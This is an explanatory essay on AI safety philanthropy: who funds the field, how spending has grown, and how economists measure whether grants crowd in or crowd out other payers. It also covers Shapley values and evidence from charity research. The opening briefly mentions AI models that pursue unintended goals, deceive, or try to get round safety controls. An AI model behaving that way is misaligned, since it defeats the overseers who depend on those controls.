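# Crowding in and crowding out: how AI safety spending changes what governments, universities and companies do

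## Who pays for AI safety work, and what is being asked

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Technical safety researchers look for ways to make AI systems do what people intend, and to detect systems that don't. The central worry in Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* is misalignment, which means that a system might pursue goals nobody gave it and hurt people in the process. AI governance work deals with the rules and institutions around the technology. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* lists policy, law, international coordination and strategic analysis under that heading. For years a handful of philanthropists paid for much of this work. Governments, universities and AI companies now pay too, so donors have to ask how their money affects what others spend.

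Redwood Research is a nonprofit laboratory that works on AI control, meaning safety measures designed to hold even when a model is trying to get round them. The foundation Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, helped Redwood start and still funds it. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reported a grant of $36 million in November 2025. The British government's AI Security Institute now also does this kind of research, according to Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025). Without the foundation's money, Britain might have done less, because it would have had no developed line of research to pick up and fewer people trained in it. It might have done more, because officials would have seen a gap and filled it themselves. Or it might have spent the same amount for its own reasons. The foundation got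 very different value for its money in each case, but an observer could not tell which case is true, because the grant, the laboratory and the institute would look the same in all three.

### The basic terms

The three cases differ in their counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the spending. If an aunt pays for her nephew's driving lessons, he might otherwise never have learned to drive, or he might have paid for the same lessons out of his summer wages. The subject is difficult mostly because nobody can observe the counterfactual.

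Outside effort is the money, staff, computing power or attention that anyone other than the funder gives to AI safety. Similarly, if one household pays for half of a new roof on the village hall, the outside effort is the money and labour its neighbours contribute.

Crowding in happens when one party's spending causes others to put more into the same goal. For example, when one family clears its front garden, neighbours who had neglected theirs for years may start clearing them too. Crowding out happens when the spending causes others to put in less. If grandparents take over a child's school fees, the parents may spend the money they had set aside on a car. Total spending on schooling stays the same, and the grandparents' money has in effect paid for the car. Economists can measure both effects with a single number, the response coefficient, which is the change in outside effort for each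 extra dollar the funder spends.

### The payers

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety work. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, through their foundation Good Ventures. It also advises other donors, and directed over $200 million from them in 2025 across all causes, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and investor, and Moskovitz joined as a second funder in 2026. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, mostly funds academics. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in the company that makes ChatGPT, is the newcomer. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), the fullest current list of such funders, lists it as giving nothing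 in 2025 and an expected $250 million in 2026. The 2026 figure is a guess, because by 1 November the foundation had not published a list of its AI grants.

Governments pay through research agencies and through national institutes that test AI models. The US National Science Foundation, for example, announced $20 million for safety research over 2023 and 2024, a quarter of it from Open Philanthropy. According to the count in *A genealogy of AI safety*, government funding overtook philanthropic funding around 2023. But the count looks incomplete, because it includes only about $1 million in grants for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. That seems too low given the size of technical grantmaking in those years. Philanthropy has also grown so fast since then that it may be ahead again.

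Universities support AI safety work through salaries, doctoral places and laboratory space, but almost nobody can say how much they contribute. Defensible estimates of academia's own contribution in 2023 range from $220,000 to $64 million, depending on whether they count only the few academics close to the safety movement or also the wider research that overlaps with theirs.

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, also employ safety teams and sometimes pay outsiders. *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains that the company keeps safety and interpretability research in-house because the work has "for-profit value" as well as public benefit. A company with that motive would presumably do some of this research regardless of what philanthropists funded.

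These payers often fund the same project. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* names Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a Georgetown University centre and a fund backed by AI companies as supporters of one research group in one year. Britain's Alignment Project, a pool of more than £27 million, is backed by Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft as well as philanthropists and the state. Each contributor to such a pool can believe that its own share was decisive, but they can't all take credit for the whole pool.

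### What they spend

No one has kept a single consistent record of the field's spending, so the best available series combines figures from several sources. The early figures come from the Centre for Effective Altruism and the careers charity 80,000 Hours, both part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good. For recent years, Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives the largest funder's own numbers, and the entries in Manifund's list add up to a rough total for philanthropy.

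| Year | Amount | What it counts | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | about $9 million | The whole field, as the Centre for Effective Altruism estimated it | At this size, most related university research under other names |
| 2019 | about $40 million | Effective altruist giving, as 80,000 Hours estimated it | Companies, governments, university budgets |
| 2022 | about $73 million | Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants | Every other payer |
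| 2024 | $168 million | Commitments by Coefficient Giving to technical safety, security and building up the field | Its work outside those headings; every other payer |
| 2025 | $351 million | The same | The same |
| 2025 | about $566 million | Sum of the funders listed by Manifund | Governments, universities, companies' own teams |
| 2026 | over $1 billion | Commitments Coefficient Giving is on track to make, same headings as 2024 | The same as 2024 |
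| 2026 | about $1.85 billion | Sum of expected giving by the funders Manifund lists | Governments, universities, companies' own teams |

The figures rise two-hundredfold from the top row to the bottom. Funding has certainly grown, but the multiple means little because the rows measure different things. Totals differ even for a single funder in a single year. Coefficient Giving counts $351 million for 2025, its public database showed $324 million for its main AI fund, and Manifund gets $409 million by adding a second fund for global catastrophic risks. The billion-dollar figure for 2026 has also been defined in two ways. In September it covered technical safety, security and field-building, while in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from May, it covered all the AI grants the organisation expected to make from Good Ventures' money.

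Funders also commit money before the work is done. Redwood's latest award, of more than $70 million, covers two years, and $68 million for the research group Epoch AI covers three, so part of what funders promised in 2026 will pay salaries in 2028 or later. Even so, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, about as much as in all of 2025.

Some of Manifund's rows overlap. For instance, Coefficient Giving supports the training organisation BlueDot Impact, which makes grants and has its own row. Manifund doubts that this changes the overall picture, and it probably doesn't. However, many entries are estimates, and several of the 2026 ones are the funders' own hopes. Manifund's database Trace covers more, listing $3.5 billion in grants from more than 800 funders, with some grants dating back to 2007. Manifund warns that AI assigned most of Trace's labels for the cause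 each grant serves, and that the totals for funders who don't report are best guesses.

Mixing the series can even hide growth. In 2025 Coefficient Giving estimated that climate philanthropy, at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, was about 20 times as large as philanthropy for AI safety and security in 2024. That implies roughly $450 million to $750 million for AI safety and security in 2024. Comparing that range with the $566 million from Manifund's rows for 2025 suggests that funding was flat, even though the largest funder doubled its commitments that year.

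The most serious omission is spending by the developers. An outsider can estimate it by guessing the size of each safety team and multiplying by about twice the typical salary, to cover benefits, offices and equipment. That method gave about $32 million a year in 2023, with a range of $19 million to $54 million, for DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the smaller firm Conjecture combined. The estimate probably missed much of their computing costs, and the companies have since grown enormously. There is therefore no good record of company spending to use in testing whether philanthropy displaces it.

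### The new money

Far larger sums may follow. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, at a listing price that valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. The company has placed 5 per cent of its stock in an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Employees have also pledged shares, which the company matches at up to three for one. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) put the fund, pledges and matches together at about $144 billion on 23 November, $12 billion less than an estimate from four days earlier, because the share price had dropped. The seven co-founders have also promised to give away 80 per cent of their holdings, worth $112 billion at the listing price. The promise is not binding, and Anthropic's stock-market filing describes the pledges as revocable.

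Little of this money can be donated yet. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reported that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November. No one has earmarked the money for AI safety either. Anthropic says its fund could make large donations to traditional nonprofits and pay particular groups of people directly, mainly citing workers who lose out to AI.

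The OpenAI Foundation has a comparable endowment. It owns roughly a quarter of OpenAI, a stake worth about $220 billion when the company was valued at about $850 billion. Its "AI resilience" programme, the part of its work closest to safety, also covers biological threats, cyberattacks and the effects of AI on young people.

Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that stock-market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, told Smith that if the owners spend a tenth of that annually, American philanthropy would gain about $40 billion a year, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. That figure covers every cause. The share for AI safety is unknown, but according to the May recruitment post, dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions into AI safety and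 governance within several years. Grantmakers may be scarcer than money. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that only 30 to 60 people in the world make grants for AI safety.

A finance ministry could overlook a field that received $9 million a year, but it is much less likely to overlook one that receives billions. The larger sum might lead the ministry to conclude either that the problem is serious or that someone else is already dealing with it.

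### Growth after a grant and growth because of it

Philanthropists paid for AI safety work early, and governments, companies and investors paid later and in larger amounts. Later funding can grow even when early grants crowd some of it out, so this sequence doesn't show that philanthropy drew in the later money. For example, a foundation might give $10 million, and a government's safety budget might then grow from $20 million to $50 million. If the budget would have reached $60 million without the grant, the grant displaced $10 million of public money, equal to its full value.

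Both kinds of spending may also respond to the same events. Coefficient Giving, which has followed the subject for a decade, says it sped up its spending because of rapid progress in AI capabilities, the rise of AI agents that write software and the revenue growth of the leading companies. Ministers, deans and company boards read the same news, and it could alarm them into spending more even without a grant.

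Funders sometimes spend more now because they expect others to give later. Coefficient Giving is expanding partly because it expects new donors and wants organisations to be ready to use their money. If those donors arrive in 2027, a chart will show its grants before theirs, even though the expectation of their money helped cause its grants.

Funders also try to pick winners. In August 2023 four people with grant budgets on Manifund's platform gave $143,000 to start Timaeus, a small research group. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, a new organisation under the researcher Geoffrey Irving, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* offers this as evidence for its programme. The ratio of later money to the first grant, about $1,100 to every dollar, is almost useless as a measure of how much funding the grant attracted or how good it was. Coefficient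 Giving was backing Irving's whole organisation, not just the part that began as Timaeus. It was also looking for large safety projects and might have given the $160 million to others. And the example is one of "a few successes" that Manifund chose in hindsight. The early grant may well have been excellent, since Timaeus had to exist before it could merge with Resolution.

Berger makes a stronger claim about Redwood and similar groups, saying they "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". That is easy to believe, but it doesn't show that the world would do less AI safety work without Redwood. Its researchers might otherwise have joined a university or a company's safety team, and the British government might have hired some of them itself.

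## How to measure whether spending attracts or displaces other effort

If r stands for the response coefficient, each extra dollar from the funder changes total effort by 1 + r dollars: the funder's own dollar plus the change in outside effort. If a foundation adds $1 million to its safety grants, the possibilities look like this:

| r | What the other payers do | Change in total effort | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
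| −1 | Spend $1 million less | None | Full crowding out |
| −0.4 | Spend $400,000 less | $600,000 more | Partial crowding out |
| 0 | Spend the same | $1 million more | No response |
| 0.5 | Spend $500,000 more | $1.5 million more | Crowding in |

The coefficient can fall below −1. For example, a ministry might cancel a $3 million programme after a $1 million grant is announced, because it concludes that someone else is handling the problem. Total effort would then shrink by $2 million.

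Any value of r applies to a particular set of payers over a particular period. Andreoni and Payne, in *Is Crowding Out Due Entirely to Fundraising?*, followed more than 8,000 charities and found that each dollar of government grants reduced private donations by about 72 cents, mainly because the charities did less fundraising. For those charities, r was therefore about −0.72. But if some of the lost donors gave to another charity with the same aim, r was closer to zero for the cause as a whole, which is usually what a funder of AI safety cares about.

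### Counting value as well as dollars

Dollars do more good in some places than in others, so a fuller formula needs three more quantities. Let v be the value of the funder's dollar, w the value of an outside dollar spent on safety, and a the value of that same outside dollar in its next best use. Then:

net value per dollar = v + r(w − a)

Each dollar the funder spends produces value v directly and moves r outside dollars into safety. Each of those outside dollars produces w in safety but would have produced a elsewhere, so the total effect is v + r(w − a). When r is negative, outside dollars leave safety for other uses.

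Suppose that v and w are both 10 and that the grant fully crowds out another payer, so r = −1. If that payer then spends the money on something worth 9, the net value is 10 − (10 − 9) = 9, a tenth less than the funder hoped for. If the payer spends it on something worth 1, the net value is 1. In both cases the grant in effect funds the other payer's next best project. Displacing a donor who will fund different safety work may therefore do little harm, while displacing a finance ministry that will spend the money on roads could waste most of the grant's value for safety.

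GiveWell, which recommends health charities to donors, works through a hypothetical example of the opposite case in *Revisiting leverage* (2018). A charity spends $5,000 on magic pills, which causes a government to spend $5,000 handing them out, and the pills save 1,000 lives. The government's money would otherwise have saved 250 lives, so the charity has added 750 lives for $5,000, or about $6.67 a life. The formula gives the same answer. The two payers together save 0.1 lives per dollar, so v and w are both 0.1, while a is 0.05 and r is 1, which gives 0.15 lives per dollar. GiveWell's older method, which added up everybody's costs, gave $10 a life.

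GiveWell applies this reasoning to real grants, including some for a programme that gives children preventive malaria drugs. *The fungibility question* (2024) put the chance that another large malaria funder would replace GiveWell's money at 20 per cent in Sokoto, a Nigerian state, and 65 per cent in Togo. It estimated that a dollar the largest such funder spends elsewhere is worth about 14 per cent as much as a dollar spent on the programme. If we use those chances as r, a dollar keeps about 83 per cent of its value in Sokoto and 44 per cent in Togo.

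Crowding in can also do harm, if it draws outside money away from a better use. Its benefit depends on the difference in value between the old use and the new one. Abraham Rowe's *The overall cost-effectiveness of an intervention often matters less than the counterfactual* (2025) compares moving $1 million from a project worth 95 units per dollar to one worth 105 with moving it from a useless project to one worth 10. Both moves add 10 million units. This seems to favour attracting money from people who currently spend it badly, though Caroline Mills, a fundraiser, replied that donors with no existing interest in a cause very rarely take it up. If Mills is right, r will often be small where w − a is large.

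### Bringing spending forward

A grant can also attract money by making a programme start sooner than it otherwise would have. Suppose a $2 million grant has a 10 per cent chance of making a government start a $100 million-a-year programme six months early. If the grant works, the government spends an extra $50 million. The expected extra spending is therefore $5 million, so r = 5 ÷ 2 = 2.5.

That calculation assumes that an earlier start adds spending. If a parliament has voted a fixed amount and the programme will stop when the money runs out, an earlier start changes when the money is spent but not the total. It may still be useful, since safety research is worth more before a dangerous system exists than after. If a grant instead leads a ministry to wait, the same calculation measures crowding out.

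The answer depends almost entirely on two guesses. If the chance is 1 per cent instead of 10, r drops to 0.25. If the grant brings the programme forward by two years instead of six months, r rises to 10. Even if the 10 per cent guess were right, an observer could not easily check it, because nine such grants in ten would attract nothing and the tenth would attract $25 for every dollar.

Funders' own estimates vary in the same way. Coefficient Giving's *How We Use Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations in Our Grantmaking* (2025) describes a grant to test a cheap heart drug against tuberculosis. Staff first assumed the trial would bring the treatment into use one year sooner. They later revised this to about three years, partly because the researcher had few other sources of funding. That change alone would triple the estimated benefit, but staff also lowered their estimate of the trial's chance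 of success and expected the drug to spread more slowly.

Such grants are attractive because public budgets are large. Open Philanthropy argued that a small percentage effect on government spending could justify a philanthropist spending a huge amount. That is true, but it also makes the estimates easy to abuse. In the $2 million example, any chance above 4 per cent gives an r above 1, and few people can tell a 4 per cent chance from a 1 per cent chance. GiveWell found the possibility that governments would later adopt a programme too hard to quantify, so it left this out of its 2018 model and weighed it by judgement instead.

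### Why leverage is a different number

Charities and foundations often report leverage, the outside money that each dollar they granted supposedly attracted. If a foundation gives $1 million to a new institute and a government gives $4 million, the foundation can report leverage of four to one. But if the government would otherwise have given the full $5 million, the grant displaced $1 million of government money, so r is −1.

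Matching rules can produce leverage automatically. One British programme that gave National Lottery money to charities required those with incomes of £5 million or more to find at least a quarter of a project's cost, so every £3 of lottery money came with at least £1 from elsewhere. Yet Andreoni, Payne and Smith (2014), in *Do grants to charities crowd out other income?*, detected no rise in these charities' total incomes after a grant. The grants were so small relative to those incomes that the study could have missed a real rise, but the matching money is not evidence that one occurred.

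Some funders try to exclude donations that would have happened anyway. Coefficient Giving looked at a national fundraising group that had spent about $300,000 and raised about $800,000 for effective charities, or $2.67 per dollar spent. In a survey, people who already knew about effective giving from elsewhere accounted for 15 per cent of the money. Staff subtracted that share, which left $2.27 per dollar. This is an improvement, but the figure still includes donations from people who would have heard about effective giving elsewhere a year later.

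Founders Pledge, which advises donors, points to two further problems with fundraising of this kind. If a $10 grant brings in $20 for a charity, the $20 might displace other gifts to that charity, which would reduce r. The people who gave the $20 would also otherwise have used it for something else, and a should include the value of that use.

### Double counting and Shapley values

Suppose a safety programme is worth 20 and would collapse if either of its two funders pulled out. Each funder can truthfully claim that the world would have lost 20 without its grant. But adding the two claims to get 40 is a mistake, because the world would lose only 20 if both funders pulled out.

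Shapley values, named after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, are a rule for sharing credit so that the shares add up to the total. The rule imagines the funders joining in every possible order, records what each adds on arrival and takes the average. With two funders, A and B, and V for the value that a group can produce, the credit due to A is:

½[V(A) − V(nobody)] + ½[V(A and B) − V(B)]

Here A adds nothing by arriving first and 20 by arriving second, so its share is 10, and so is B's.

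Sempere (2019) argued in *Shapley values* that donors should choose what to fund using Shapley values, which divide credit for a project among its contributors. In one example, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly pay for a project worth 15, or each can pay for a separate project worth 10. If each tries to maximise their own impact, both prefer the joint project, because each can claim all 15. This produces 15 in total instead of 20. Shapley values give each of them 7.5 for the joint project and 10 for a separate one, so they choose the separate projects.

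Funders' counterfactual impacts can also add up to less than the value of what they funded. If either of two funders would have paid for a whole programme alone, each has a counterfactual impact of zero. Shapley values split the credit equally between them.

David Manheim's *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* made a related complaint about GiveWell's practice of discounting the value of its spending where another funder might step in. He thought this encouraged funders to push costs onto one another when they should be cooperating.

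Shapley values can lead to bad decisions when other people have already committed their money. If Bob has paid his $1,000 towards the joint project, Alice can add 15 by completing it or 10 by going elsewhere. If she went by the original Shapley values of 7.5 and 10, she would go elsewhere and add 5 less. Manheim accepted that Shapley values should apply only to decisions that are still open, but argued that a large funder's decisions are rarely the last, since other funders adjust to them year after year.

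A commenter on Manheim's article showed how the rule can also lead to too much effort. Three teams can each try to solve a problem worth 8. Each attempt costs 2 and has an independent 50 per cent chance of success. The total expected gain after costs is 2 with either one or two teams, but only 1 with three. All three go ahead because an equal share of that gain is still positive for each team. The third team adds only 1 in expected value at a cost of 2, which it would have seen by calculating what it would add to the other two teams' work.

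The shares of credit also depend on who counts as a separate party. Sempere imagined an Indian state that pays for vaccinations while a small charity sends reminders. The charity's cost per extra vaccination is $0.40 if the state counts as one body, but $2.20 if it counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary, although nobody acts differently. Anyone dividing credit for a British safety institute would have to decide whether the Treasury, the sponsoring department and the institute are one party or three.

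Even with the parties settled, calculating Shapley values requires knowing the value that every possible combination of them would have produced. *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism* (Côté and Steuwer, 2022) considers Shapley values suitable in principle for work that pays off only after enough people join in, such as campaigns to end a harmful custom. But nobody knows in advance how many people are enough, so nobody can work out the shares, and much policy work has the same problem.

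Shapley values are therefore better for dividing credit afterwards than for choosing the next grant. They would stop every contributor to a shared pool from claiming credit for all of it. For a funder deciding whether to add money, v + r(w − a) is the better guide, as long as r includes how the others will react. Combining the two approaches can discount a grant's benefit twice for the same reason. Coefficient Giving may have done this when it estimated the benefit of a cheap test for lead in paint. It assumed that its grant would bring the test forward by eight years, then kept 80 per cent of the result as its share of the credit. The second step was a mistake if the eight years already measured what the grant changed.

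### Finding r in practice

Outside spending can rise after a grant for other reasons, so a funder that wants to find r needs to estimate what others would have spent without the grant.

Refused applicants can serve as a comparison group for funded ones. Andreoni and colleagues studied 5,071 applications to the lottery programme from 2002 to 2005, about 61 per cent of which succeeded. Assessors scored each proposal, but committees didn't follow the scores strictly, so some charities won grants while others with similar scores didn't. The economists checked that the two groups' incomes had grown at similar rates before the decisions, then compared how they changed afterwards. They repeated the comparison using only close calls, such as strong proposals that failed at crowded meetings and weaker ones that won at quiet meetings.

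For charities with incomes between £10,000 and £100,000, each pound of grant raised total income by about £1.00 over five years, so r was roughly zero. For those with incomes between £100,000 and £1 million, the rise was £0.93 after three years and £1.64 after five. Taken at face value, two more years of follow-up moved r from slightly negative to 0.64. But the £1.64 figure was only weakly distinguishable from £1, and it fell to £1.11 when the comparison was limited to borderline applications considered at the same meeting. The study is good evidence that lottery grants didn't displace much of these charities' other income, but weak evidence that they attracted more.

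The method would be harder to use in AI safety, where the same few funders see most applications. If one funder backs a laboratory and a second gives its money instead to a laboratory the first refused, the comparison will show crowding out even though no money has left the field.

A simpler check is to find out what happened to projects the funder turned down. GiveWell did this with mosquito-net distributions that a charity had considered but not funded, and found that other funders had picked up some of them. It has done this only occasionally. When a reader asked in 2024 where its percentages came from, a staff member called them "necessarily subjective guesses" and hoped to do more of these checks. An AI safety funder could look up its own rejected proposals after two years with little effort. It should concentrate on those it almost funded, because a bad proposal's failure to find money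 is poor evidence about what would have happened to a good one.

Natural experiments are events that change a funder's spending for reasons unrelated to how promising or urgent the field looks. A crowded lottery meeting is one example. A jump in an AI company's share price would be a bad one, because the progress that made its shareholders richer might also alarm governments. The dates when Anthropic's staff can start giving away their shares may be more useful, because the company's listing set them. But other funders know these dates and could adjust their spending in advance.

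A single decision, such as creating a government institute, has no comparison group. Researchers can study it through process tracing, reconstructing the decision from documents, dates and interviews. They would check whether a plan or budget existed before the grant being studied, which would count against the grant's influence, and whether officials relied on work the grant paid for.

A campaign in Malawi shows the limits of such evidence. LEEP (2021), a charity that works against lead paint, reports that it tested paint there in late 2020 and gave the results to the national standards bureau, which then committed to start enforcing lead limits. With so few steps between the tests and the commitment, it is plausible that the tests mattered. But to estimate the benefit, LEEP also had to assume how long regulation would have taken without its work. It chose nine years, which it called a guess.

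The effects of most policy work are harder to trace. Open Philanthropy noted that many of philanthropy's claimed policy successes were diffuse and sometimes took more than ten years. In such cases, a careful history might show that r was above zero, but not whether it was 0.1 or 10.

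## Why other payers might give less, or more

AI safety research is close to what economists call a public good, which benefits people whether or not they helped pay for it. If a laboratory publishes a reliable way to detect deceptive models, every government and company can use it, including those that gave the laboratory nothing. Each payer is therefore tempted to let the others pay. Economists built a theory of charity on that temptation, and r is negative in the simplest version of that theory.

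### Two donors and an outsider

Suppose that two donors have $100 each and care about only two things: the money they keep and the total that goes to the public good. Multiplying one by the other gives each donor's utility, a score for how satisfied the donor is. If the first donor gives x and the second gives y, the first donor's utility is:

(100 − x)(x + y)

Each dollar given moves a dollar from the first bracket to the second. The product is largest when the brackets are equal, so the donor gives until 100 − x = x + y. The second donor faces the same choice, so y = x and 100 − x = 2x. Each gives about $33.30, for a total of about $66.70. Both would be more satisfied if each gave $50, but a donor who expects the other to give $50 does best by giving only $25.

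Now an outsider adds $10. The donors stop giving when 100 − x = 2x + 10, so each gives $30 and the total is $70. Together they have cut their gifts by about $6.70, so r is −0.67. The outsider has in effect made the donors $10 richer, and they spend a third of it on the public good and the rest on themselves. Crowding out is greater with more donors. With n donors like these, r is −n/(n + 1), which is −0.9 for nine donors.

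If a government instead raises the $10 by taxing each donor $5, the condition becomes 95 − x = 2x + 10, and each donor gives about $28.30. Each still pays $33.30 in all, but $5 of it is now compulsory. The total is $66.70, the same as before the tax, so r is −1.

Warr proved in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution of Income* (1983) that this doesn't depend on the particular utility function. Moving income between people who already give leaves the total unchanged, even if some are far more generous than others, as long as nobody loses more than they were giving. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian extended the result in *On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (1986) and showed that larger transfers change the total because they change who gives. In the example, a $40 tax on each donor would end their giving, but the public good would then receive $80.

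Laboratory evidence supports the theorem fairly well. In *Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision*, experimenters unexpectedly moved income between members of a group. The group's total contribution stayed the same, but individuals changed their contributions by less than the theorem predicts.

### Which case resembles AI safety

A foundation that pays for AI safety resembles the outsider. Its money comes from a private fortune, so a grant takes nothing from the budgets of ministries, universities or companies. Government spending on AI safety is also closer, from a philanthropist's point of view, to the outside gift than to the tax. Nearly all the taxpayers who pay for Britain's AI Security Institute give nothing to AI safety themselves. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020) explain in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian* that Warr's result fails when a transfer involves people who don't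 give.

The figure of −0.67 comes from one convenient utility function, so only its sign is useful for AI safety, and even the sign depends on assumptions that often fail there. In the model, money displaces gifts from people who already give. A finance ministry that spends nothing on AI safety can't spend less, but it may start later because others are paying. A third donor with only $60 would give nothing alongside the two in the example but about $6.70 if one of them left, and this displacement wouldn't appear in the donor's giving record.

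Warr's proof also covers only one public good and doesn't extend directly to a field like AI safety, which includes several. A payer who sees that interpretability is well funded may move to AI control or policy work, in which case the field loses little. The model also fits companies badly because they benefit privately from making their own products safer.

The assumption that donors know what everyone else gives probably fits AI safety better than ordinary charity. *Crowding-out or crowding-in* (de Wit, Bekkers and Wiepking) reports that donors know very little about how much government money charities receive. In AI safety, a few dozen grantmakers read many of the same proposals, so they are much better placed to notice when someone else has funded a project.

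### Warm glow

The simple model also makes some false predictions. *Twenty surprising years of BBV* (Andreoni and Kanbur, 2007) notes that, in the model, givers with the same preferences all end up with the same amount to spend on themselves, whatever their incomes. A billionaire and a student who gave to the same cause would live equally well. *Privately provided public goods in a large economy* (Andreoni, 1988) showed that, in the model, the share of people who give shrinks towards zero as the population grows, whereas real charities have millions of donors.

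The trouble comes from assuming that donors value their gifts only for what they add to the total. Andreoni dropped that assumption in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* (1990). People may also give out of guilt, sympathy or social pressure, or for the pleasure of giving, which Andreoni called a "warm glow".

Multiplying each donor's utility by the size of their own gift adds warm glow to the two-donor example. Each donor then gives $60 when there is no outside money. If an outsider adds $10, each gift falls only to about $59.40. If the $10 instead comes from a tax on the donors, each gift falls to about $56.40 and the total rises by about $2.70, whereas without warm glow the total did not change.

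| Where the extra $10 comes from | r if donors care only about the total | r with warm glow |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider | −0.67 | −0.13 |
| A tax on the two donors | −1 | −0.73 |

Institutions have similar motives. A minister may want to open a national institute, and a foundation may want its own programme, even if someone else already funds similar work. An outside grant would then displace little of their spending. But de Wit, Bekkers and Wiepking object that "warm glow" is a catch-all for habit, reputation, duty and guilt. The concept can explain why crowding out is incomplete, but it doesn't help predict which payers will cut back.

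### How a grant can draw money in

Warm glow reduces crowding out in this model but can't produce crowding in. A grant can crowd in other money only if it changes what other payers know or what their money can achieve.

Payers often can't judge an organisation's quality themselves, so when a funder that has studied it closely gives it a large sum, others may take the grant as evidence that the organisation is good. Heutel (2012), in *Crowding Out and Crowding In of Private Donations and Government Grants*, looked for this effect in the tax returns of American nonprofits. Government grants attracted private donations, and the effect was larger for younger charities. That fits the signalling explanation, because donors know less about a new charity and can learn more from a grant to it. The same may apply to AI safety organisations, many of which are only a few years old.

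Heutel also tested whether private donations affected government grants, which matters more to a foundation hoping to influence a ministry, and found no evidence that they did. De Wit, Bekkers and Wiepking cite studies of American higher education in which private giving reduced government subsidies because it let politicians spend the money elsewhere. These findings give a foundation little reason to assume that its spending will lead officials to spend more.

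Private donors may follow a foundation's grant more readily. Kryvoruchko (2012), in *Does Foundation Giving Stimulate or Suppress Private Giving?*, modelled a foundation that knows a charity's quality and individual donors who see only the size of its grant. A larger grant makes the donors' own gifts less necessary, but it also suggests that the charity is better than they thought, and r is positive if the second effect is larger. In data on 3,933 Canadian social welfare and community charities from 1997 to 2007, each extra dollar from foundations raised private donations by about $2.

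The size of that effect is uncertain. A simpler analysis in the same paper gave $3.40 to $4.40, but foundations and individuals may both favour charities that are doing well, which would inflate the estimate. Kryvoruchko got the $2 figure by using information about the foundations to predict each charity's grants. The version of the study in the thesis *Three Essays in Public Economics* put the effect at $3.70. All these figures cover only the charity that gets the grant, so the gain to the cause as a whole may be smaller.

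Funders who can judge quality for themselves learn less from someone else's grant. *Crowding-Out Charitable Contributions in Canada*, Andreoni and Payne's study of more than 6,000 charities, found that individuals' gifts hardly changed when a charity received government money. Donations fell because foundations and other charities gave less and special fundraising activities brought in less. This suggests that an AI safety grant may encourage a new funder while leading an established one to spend its money elsewhere.

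*Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?* (Andreoni, 2019) explains how start-up costs can also produce crowding in. Suppose that a laboratory costs $120 to open and is worth nothing until it opens. Our two donors have $100 each, so neither can open it alone, and if each expects the other to give nothing, both give nothing. If an outsider puts in $30, either donor could pay the rest alone, and it no longer makes sense for both to give nothing. They might settle on $45 each. The outsider's $30 has then drawn in $90, so r is 3.

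But the donors might have trusted each other from the start and given $60 each. Then the outsider's $30 saves them $15 each, and r is −1. The same grant can have either effect, depending on what the donors expected of each other. Professional fundraisers seem to take the risk of deadlock seriously. Andreoni describes a rule of thumb that fundraisers for a new building should collect about 30 per cent of their target from a few large donors before announcing the campaign. The argument that a grant can break a deadlock is strongest for the first grant to a new laboratory or an expensive computing cluster, and much weaker for the tenth grant to a group that is already running.

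Early grants also leave behind trained staff, software and tested methods. These let later payers achieve more with each dollar, but don't necessarily lead them to spend more. In the original two-donor example, doubling what a dollar buys leaves both gifts at $33.30. The donors get more safety for the same money, a benefit that r doesn't measure. Outside spending is more likely to rise if payers have close alternatives. A science ministry choosing between AI safety and battery research, for instance, might favour whichever field has enough people ready to do the work.

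Showing that a problem can be worked on at all may matter more. Officials will struggle to commission research if their advisers think nobody knows where to begin, and a few early results can change the advisers' minds. Redwood's work on AI control may have done this in Britain. Charity data is a poor test of this idea, because charities such as food banks rarely have to prove that their work is possible. Studies of research funding are a better test.

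### Charities that stop asking for money

Donors may give less after a grant because the charity does less fundraising. Andreoni and Payne separated this effect from donors' own reactions in a study of American charities. After an extra $1,000 of government grants, the average charity spent $137 less on fundraising and lost $772 in donations as a result. Donors responded to the grant itself by giving $45 more, so donations fell by $727 overall. Counting the $137 it saved on fundraising, the charity ended up $410 better off.

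A charity may cut back on fundraising even though a dollar spent on it brings in more than five. Many managers set a target for the year and stop once they reach it, and some see fundraising as a distraction from the charity's real work. Watchdogs also mark charities down for spending heavily on it. The total amount of crowding out is more certain than how it splits between reduced fundraising and donors' own reactions. When Andreoni and Payne changed which types of charity they included, donors' own reactions accounted for up to 30 per cent of the total.

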